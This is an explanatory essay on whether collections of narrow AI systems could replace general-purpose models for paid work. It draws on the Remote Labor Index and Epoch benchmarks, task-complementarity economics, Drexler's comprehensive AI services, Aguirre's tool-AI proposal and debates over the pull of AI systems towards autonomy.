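Two benchmarks, or standard tests, measure AI on paid work of different sizes. OpenAI's GDPval uses separate tasks from a range of occupations, such as writing a document. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects. If separate tasks added up to a whole project, a model that did well on the tasks should also do well on projects made up of similar tasks.

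RLI has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

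When RLI came out, the best AI agent scored 2.5 per cent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best systems may now do considerably better.

One project asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. Anyone who judged the picture alone might have accepted it, but the client needed the picture, the model and the plan to show the same bathroom.

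An AI with the same underlying ability could score much lower on whole projects than on separate tasks, because every part of a project has to be acceptable. If a project has ten parts and an AI does each acceptably 83 per cent of the time, with independent failures, it will complete about 16 per cent of projects without a bad part.

However, there is evidence against this as the main reason for RLI's low scores. Projects that take a person longer should usually have more parts and more chances to fail, but the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with length. Models failed at some fairly quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Hours are only a rough guide to the number of parts, but this suggests that many projects fail because the AI lacks one particular ability, which is more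 like a single task at 0.3 than ten tasks at 0.83.

The benchmarks also differ in ways that have nothing to do with combining tasks:

- RLI includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio, which require specialist software that AI agents still find hard to operate.
- The two benchmarks use different briefs, graders and standards, and a model's result depends on the time, money and tools that testers give it. For the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours and usually $50 to spend, or $150 for Fable 5.
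- Automated grading can change the result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that would have given GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent on RLI, nearly three times what human evaluators gave it. OpenAI likewise says that GDPval's automated grader cannot fully replace experts.

RLI does not test whole jobs either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both benchmarks use well-defined, relatively self-contained work, so high scores would not mean that AI could automate digital professions from end to end. A freelance project already has a brief and a price, and somebody else has decided what the client needs.

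*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) aimed to get closer to ordinary employment by testing models on work that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context, use tools and meet the standards Epoch expects of its staff. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task.

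Epoch's 65 per cent is compatible with RLI's 15.8 per cent because Epoch's score gives credit for meeting some of a list of requirements, while an RLI project passes or fails as a whole. If an employer has to redo work that meets two-thirds of the requirements, the useful score is closer to zero.

All the leading systems in these tests were general-purpose models. Their failures show that breadth is not enough to complete a project, though their rapid improvement suggests that they may later succeed. No comparable test has given the same projects to a set of narrow systems, so the results cannot show which approach combines tasks better.

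### Two tasks and a whole economy

Complementary tasks can also limit how much an economy gains from automation. If software and legal advice became cheap and plentiful, people would still need houses and hip replacements. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

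Take an economy with 100 workers and two equally weighted tasks, A and B. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

output = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

where A and B are the amounts of each task done. With 50 workers on each task, and each worker doing one unit, output is 2 ÷ (1/50 + 1/50) = 50. Now a machine makes task A free and unlimited, so 1/A falls to zero. If the workers stay where they are, output is 2 ÷ (1/50) = 100, which is double. If all 100 workers move to task B, output is 200, or four times the original.

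Output can't exceed that unless something also improves task B. Most of the gain also comes early. If the workers don't move, a machine that makes task A ten times as productive raises output to 91, and making the machine infinitely better adds only another 9.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay | Output if all workers move to task B |
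|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Theory doesn't settle which row is right. Demirer and colleagues show that, under some extra assumptions, firms like those in their model add up to an economy with an elasticity below 1, but their result is consistent with any value below 1. *How to AI?* describes simulations by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which the shrinking set of tasks that still need people holds output down for a long time, even when AI makes most tasks extremely productive.

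Elasticity of substitution may also differ between production and consumption. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which a problem anywhere in a supply chain can cut output sharply, but consumers switch easily between finished products. In this model, the economy depends heavily on whatever it produces best. A narrow AI system could therefore matter a great deal if it made an entire product much cheaper, but much less if it improved only one of several components a product needs.

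### Broad automation and research

The largest benefit from a narrow system might come from research, because a discovery can raise productivity everywhere. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that a technology able to automate only research and development (R&D) would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same technology would create more value doing everything else.

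Part of Erdil and Barnett's case is that there is far more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating R&D. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public R&D, so R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

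One objection is that these figures understate the value of research, because other firms and later generations receive much of the benefit. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all the growth that capital and labour do not explain, the evidence would imply that a 1 per cent increase in research spending raises output by about 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises it by about 0.6 per cent. Both figures come from an economy where research and labour grow slowly, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI multiplied either one a thousandfold.

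AI research may be a special case, because better AI could do more AI research, which could make AI better still. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this loop would get far without more computing power for experiments. If thinking and experiments are as complementary as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, the acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. But they say there is no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and the table shows how much the result changes with it. At 0.9, the limit would be so high that it might not matter.

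They also argue that a system that could do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The rest include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They expect AI to have taken over many routine jobs by the time it can do all of these tasks.

This is a good argument against expecting a narrow system to replace researchers. It is weaker against the claim that a narrow system can speed up research, since AlphaFold has been useful to biologists even though it can't prepare tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett answer that engineers have automated large parts of research before, including much of the programming, and that the benefits were modest. But they judged the tasks at about the time of GPT-4.5, and AI agents have since become much better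 at using ordinary software.

If most of the value lies in ordinary work, a few brilliant narrow systems will capture only a small part of it. Capturing more means covering many kinds of tasks, which could be done by one general system or by thousands of narrow ones. Erdil and Barnett's figures are about which tasks are valuable, so they aren't evidence for either option over the other.

### Another narrow system, a person or a general system

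When one task holds back a job or an economy, another narrow system may remove the bottleneck. A wholesaler that has automated its orders, prices and invoices may now lose the most time to typing in delivery notes. Somebody can specify that task, and document-reading software can probably do it. The bottleneck then moves to another task, and the wholesaler can check whether a narrow system could do that one too.

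A person may be the better choice for a remaining task that is hard to specify or too small to justify the fixed costs of a system. For example, a customer might call to say that the wrong paint has arrived, that the builders leave on Friday, and that the shade may be fine for the hallway anyway. One employee can handle these calls for several branches, and can do it well because the other tasks no longer take up any time. The wholesaler can therefore automate most of the work without fully replacing its employees.

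A general system becomes attractive when narrow systems leave many parts of a job undone and those parts keep changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and combining tasks in new ways. Each new combination may require a new connection between narrow systems, while a person or a general-purpose model may need only new instructions. The model still has to be good enough at the bottleneck task. If it does that task at 30% of full quality, the output is worth 30% of its full value, however many other things the model can do.

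The argument that narrow AI is enough is also likely to be weakest for the tasks left over. Employers start by automating the tasks that suit narrow systems best, so the remaining tasks tend to be unpredictable, small or dependent on context. Wages then shift to those tasks. In the economy with two tasks, half of all wages originally went to task A. Once the machine made that task free and the workers moved, all wages went to task B, which the machine could not do.

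## Collections of specialised systems in place of a general one

If someone could quickly and cheaply build a narrow system for each new task as it appeared, the collection might grow to cover all paid work, even though no system in it was general and nobody had specified every task in advance. This is the strongest reply to the objections about work, because new narrow systems could then do the tasks that seem to need a person or a general system.

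### Comprehensive AI Services

The fullest version of the reply comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems are valuable for the services they provide. A service is a task that a system does for a client, which may be a person or another program. Large services use smaller ones, as a self-driving car uses services for perception and planning.
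2. Developing a service is also a service. It includes interpreting a request, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it once people have used it. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these as well, because AI research consists of human tasks.
3. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection that can build a service for any new task has this ability, so the collection is generally intelligent even if no single part of it is.

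Suppose a chain of florists wants to forecast how many tulips each shop will sell. A development service asks how long tulips keep, chooses a forecasting method, trains a model on past sales and tests it on last month's. The florists have bought a narrow system that can only forecast tulip sales, while the ability to learn new tasks stays with the service that built it.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering part of the space like a tile. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps are tasks that no service can do yet. When a request falls into a gap, a development service builds a new service for it, which is slow and uses a lot of resources the first time. The development service may be able to adapt a neighbouring service, so what the collection has learned about one task can help with another.

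The collection also needs a way to match requests to services. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service with a long list of numbers, arranged so that a task and a suitable service have similar lists. By 2017 researchers had a method that could find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million such lists in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. But a close match only means that the service's description is similar to the task's, so the service may still fail at the task.

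### Generality and autonomy

Drexler was arguing against the common assumption that a generally intelligent AI must be a single agent pursuing its own goals in the world, not against generality itself. That assumption confuses generality with autonomy. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them.

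An AI system can have a lot of autonomy and very little generality, like a robotaxi, or the reverse, like a chatbot that only answers questions. Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) would be as general as any AGI, but Drexler thinks it would not need goals of its own, since each service could do its task and stop.

### Where the breadth goes

A development service that builds a forecaster for florists and then a filing system for a coroner has to learn about both fields, which seems to require broad learning. Drexler answers that the service could itself coordinate narrower services, such as one for choosing a design and another for selecting an algorithm. This is plausible for the technical steps, which are much the same for florists and coroners, but less so for interpreting the request, because the subject changes every time.

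Drexler allows for some services to be broad, and even a translation service might use a deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. Customers could therefore do all their work with narrow products made by a much broader system, as they would under Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal for fast-learning AI.

Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide a service beyond Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. That is true by definition, since a comprehensive collection leaves nothing out, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build such a collection from narrow parts.

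### General-purpose models after 2019

Drexler's work came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Many readers concluded from it that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread slowly across the economy.

The main criticism since then is that this picture leaves out general-purpose models, which developers train once and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Because nearly all the investment is needed for the first task and very little for later ones, a long period of slow progress could give way to a sudden spread of automation across many tasks. Only a few companies can afford to build the best shared models, so the supply of narrow products may depend on them. These products may also share faults. If a shared model confuses American and European dates, the versions for invoices, prescriptions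 and court deadlines could all do so, whereas separately built systems would be less likely to fail together.

Looking back in 2023, Drexler thought the abstract model had held up well, but acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could easily adapt it to any one of these roles, so generality had made specialising easier. Drexler conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, the argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. General agents also seemed easier to achieve than Drexler had thought.

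Drexler still saw no good argument for preferring one powerful agent to an organised set of systems with limited roles. But this is now mainly a view about autonomy. It allows for the same general-purpose model to fill every role, with each use kept narrow, and in that case the collection would not show that narrow systems are enough.

### Societies of domain-specific models

Belova and colleagues want to return to specialists by joining small expert models into "societies", which would work on a question in four stages. A front-end model, the orchestrator, interprets the question, then splits it into parts and sends each to a suitable specialist. The specialists consult one another, and a final stage combines their answers and checks them against sources such as clinical guidelines or physical laws.

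For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the orchestrator might use models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The kidney model has to run before the drug model, because whether a medicine is safe depends on how well the kidneys are working. A hospital could later add a model for a rare disease without retraining the others, although the orchestrator would have to learn when to use it.

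The experiments that Belova and colleagues describe mostly test single specialist models. In one, researchers used a medical knowledge graph, a map of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. They followed paths through the graph to generate more than 24,000 reasoning problems and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. It significantly outperformed larger general-purpose models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on paths of up to three links could also answer questions that required four or five, and it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest ones. Belova and colleagues declare patent applications on related methods as a financial interest.

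These are good results for specialised training, but they do not show whether a cardiology model and a pharmacology model together would give better advice than one general-purpose model. The paper's closest example of a working society is A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that made 36 target compounds in 17 days. Belova and colleagues describe it as having separate agents for forming hypotheses, planning syntheses and running the equipment. All of these agents work on making materials, so A-Lab is some evidence that specialised systems can divide up one kind of work, but it is not evidence that they can cover many kinds.

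The proposed society also relies on general-purpose models. Belova and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a small general-purpose model, and they suggest making specialists by fine-tuning existing models such as Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama. They expect societies to approach the breadth of AGI as they grow, which would make a single all-knowing model redundant. They may be right, but such a society would still need individual systems with some breadth.

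### A firm, a router and a model with adapters

Drexler, like Belova and colleagues, compares a collection of specialised systems to a human organisation, in which chemists, accountants and engineers achieve together what none of them could alone. Such a firm is broader than any of its employees, but each employee has the breadth of an ordinary adult. A chemist who sees that a supplier has charged twice for the same solvent can tell the accountant, though nobody hired her to read invoices. A model that knows only chemistry would not notice the double charge. The success of firms therefore shows that specialising is useful among workers who are already general, and it is weak evidence about what narrow machines could do together.

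A router is a program that reads each request and picks a model to handle it. Seen from outside, a collection of 1,000 narrow models behind a router can do 1,000 tasks. It has great breadth of performance but, if nobody adds to it, no breadth of learning. This is close to MIRI's Kludge AI. Adding a service that builds new models would give the collection breadth of learning too, if the service could handle unfamiliar kinds of work.

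A third arrangement uses one large model with 1,000 adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train for one task and attach to a shared model, which they leave unchanged. If the shared model has 10 billion parameters and each adapter has 10 million, the whole arrangement has 20 billion, whereas 1,000 separate models the size of the shared one would have 10 trillion. If the shared model is a general-purpose language model, it can do many tasks without any adapters, so the arrangement is one general system with 1,000 narrow uses rather than a collection of narrow systems.

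| | One component | Everything together | With someone adding new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of human specialists | As broad as an educated adult | Broader than any employee | Learns new work by hiring and training |
| Router and 1,000 narrow models | Narrow | Does many tasks but learns none | Learns as fast as the builder can work |
| General-purpose model with 1,000 adapters | The shared model is already broad | Broad | Learns many new tasks cheaply |

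The individual models behind the router can be called narrow and the system as a whole general. A test that scores only answers would measure the whole system. Ten narrow models, each perfect at one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, could in principle score 100 per cent together.

What an employer buys is a useful guide to which unit should be judged as narrow or broad. If a company buys 1,000 separate programs and its staff decide when to use each, it relies on narrow systems and on the breadth of its staff. If it buys one product that makes these decisions, it relies on a broad system with narrow parts. If that product keeps up with new work only because the vendor's engineers keep extending it, the broad ability to learn is in the vendor's organisation, including its people.

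### How much breadth the router needs

A router does not always need to be broad. When users pick from a menu, they have already made the difficult decision about which system suits their request. A program that sorts requests into 1,000 fixed categories is also doing a single task, as an address reader does, even though the requests come from many fields.

Requests that need several models are harder to route. A customer of a paint company might ask whether an order can still reach Norway before the import rules change. The answer depends on stock, shipping times and customs law. With 1,000 models, there are 999,000 ways to use two different ones in sequence and about 997 million ways to use three. Nobody can write down in advance which sequence suits which request, so the router has to choose one based on what the customer means. It also has to detect when the answers conflict or when no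 model is suitable. Otherwise, it could send the cholera patient to a system like MYCIN, pass on the answer and repeat MYCIN's mistake.

This kind of router needs to know about many fields, but it may not need to know much about each. A family doctor can refer a patient to a heart surgeon without being able to operate. Belova and colleagues may therefore be right that a small model could do the job, and most of the system's skill could still be in the specialised systems. This would be similar to what Nilsson expected in 1995, a general program that uses specialised ones as tools. Its success would show that specialised systems are useful, but not that they can do the work without a general one.

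### Aguirre's proposal to build tools and forgo AGI

Some people want to stop short of AGI even if it would be useful. One is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised in 2025) calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. According to the essay's website, unchecked development of AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose will "almost inevitably" lead to machines replacing people.

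The summary on Keep the Future Human gives Aguirre's definition of AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties falls outside the definition. For example, AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task, and a robotaxi is autonomous but can only drive.

Aguirre favours "tool AI" as the alternative. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes tool AI as a combination of narrow systems, general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, and guaranteed human control. Its examples include coding assistants, research tools and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Because the proposal includes some general-purpose AI, a paralegal could still use one model to draft a contract, summarise a judgment and write to a client. Aguirre wants to give up systems that do all of this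 at the level of top experts without anyone in charge.

Aguirre also says that full AGI would have the combined intelligence of a large group of top human experts. By that standard, a comprehensive collection of narrow services that ran itself would be AGI too, and building it from small pieces would not make it more acceptable.

*Engineering the future*, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, is too optimistic in promising "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool, because human control takes time. Suppose a report used to take ten hours to write, and an AI system can now write it in a minute, but a person needs an hour to check it. As long as the check takes an hour, it limits the rise in output per worker to tenfold, however good the AI becomes. A society that gave up full replacement of labour could still keep very large gains. It would also keep people in work,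 which is part of Aguirre's aim.

A rule requiring AI to be narrow would sacrifice different work from a rule limiting its autonomy. Firms could still let an address-reading system run unsupervised, but they would lose the cheap help that general-purpose models give with thousands of small tasks. The loss from forgoing AGI therefore depends on whether a society restricts autonomy, generality or only the combination of the two. If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value lies in broad automation, a strict limit on generality would probably be expensive unless narrow systems became very cheap to build.

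### Generality debt

Another reason to give up AGI as a goal is that it may lead to bad research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal is so vague and contested that it stops researchers from choosing better ones. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion that everyone who uses the term wants the same thing. Another, the "goal lottery", is adopting a goal because of luck or incentives when its merits don't justify it. They put OpenAI's economic definition of AGI in this category.

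The trap most relevant to narrow AI is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's generality or flexibility to put off important engineering, scientific or social decisions. The term is based on "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that save time now but take more work to fix later. For example, a hospital might buy a general-purpose assistant for its wards without deciding what staff should use it for. Nurses start asking it about doses, a use nobody has tested. A year later the hospital has to work out which uses are safe, retrain the staff and review the decisions they made with it. If the hospital had bought a dose checker instead, it would have had to decide at the start what the checker should do and how accurate it had to be.

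Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing a variety of tasks, being trainable for any task, and succeeding on data unlike the training data. A researcher who says only that a system should be "more general" has not said which of these to measure or why it would be good. General systems are also harder to test, because engineers normally check that a product works under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for everything has none.

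This is a convincing case for saying what a system is for, but a weaker one for narrow systems, because generality debt comes from failing to decide on a use and not from the tool itself. A hospital could buy the general-purpose assistant, allow it only to summarise notes, and test it on that. Like financial debt, generality debt can also be worth taking on. The charity that needed a bookkeeper could not have listed in advance what the job would involve, so a flexible helper would let it put off decisions it could not yet make.

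Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones, and they want a wider range of people to help choose them. They accept that some attempts to define AGI better might avoid the traps they describe. But they think that AGI appeals to people because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix. Their argument is about what researchers should aim for, so somebody could accept all of it and still find that a general-purpose model is the best tool for most of those specific goals.

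### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They expect no particular level of ability to mark a sudden change in AI's effects on the world, and think that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were obvious to everyone and changed world politics at once.

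Their main reason is that AI affects the economy only when people put it to use. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computers. A general-purpose model might be able to do a job long before any employer has made the arrangements for it to do so, and many of those arrangements are specific to one industry.

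They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do, such as spending money or giving orders. For example, a bank can let a simple program move millions while giving a very capable model no access to its accounts. This distinction is close to the one between generality and autonomy.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the proposal to forgo AGI has no clear point at which to stop. Aguirre agrees that the term has never been well defined and that people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single "human level". But a rule can work without a natural boundary. Towns set speed limits of 30 miles an hour even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed. A limit on AI would have to be one that inspectors could check, and it is easier to check whether a system can make payments without approval than whether it is generally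 intelligent.

### The pull towards general models and agents

A general-purpose model saves money through shared costs and lets a customer try a new use without buying anything new. An office could choose a general model for both reasons and still have a person approve everything it does.

There is also a separate pressure to make AI systems autonomous. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will tend to turn AI tools into agents because agents are more useful, partly because keeping a person involved takes time. Suppose a program recommends 200 purchases a day and a clerk spends three minutes approving each one, which takes ten hours. If the company lets the program make the 160 smallest purchases by itself, the clerk's work falls to two hours. The company may raise the size limit the next year, and a series of such sensible steps turns the tool into an agent.

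A system that can choose its own actions can also decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. Branwen expected such systems to learn better as a result, and to become better than passive ones even at the work passive tools do, such as answering questions.

Events have largely gone the way Branwen expected. The systems in the Remote Labor Index and PostTrainBench are language models that developers have turned into agents. They open files, run programs and look for data without asking at each step. But Branwen's argument applies to narrow systems too. The purchasing program is still narrow when it places its own orders, and few passengers would pay for a robotaxi that could not drive itself. Systems can therefore become more autonomous without becoming more general, and a rule that allowed only narrow AI would not prevent this.

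Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to resist using AI without adequate oversight, because mistakes are expensive, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. That incentive is most likely to work where the company that makes the mistake also pays for it. For example, a firm whose program accidentally orders 10,000 tulips has a strong reason to add a check. The incentive is weaker for harm to other people, the kind that worries Aguirre.

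Drexler thought that ordinary competition gave companies little reason to build an AGI agent when a collection of services could do the same work. He still expected people to build one unless someone actively prevented it, partly because so many have long wanted to. Such a collection would make this easier, since it could build any AI system on request, including an autonomous general agent. A society that relied on the collection to avoid AGI would have to make sure it refused requests for such an agent.
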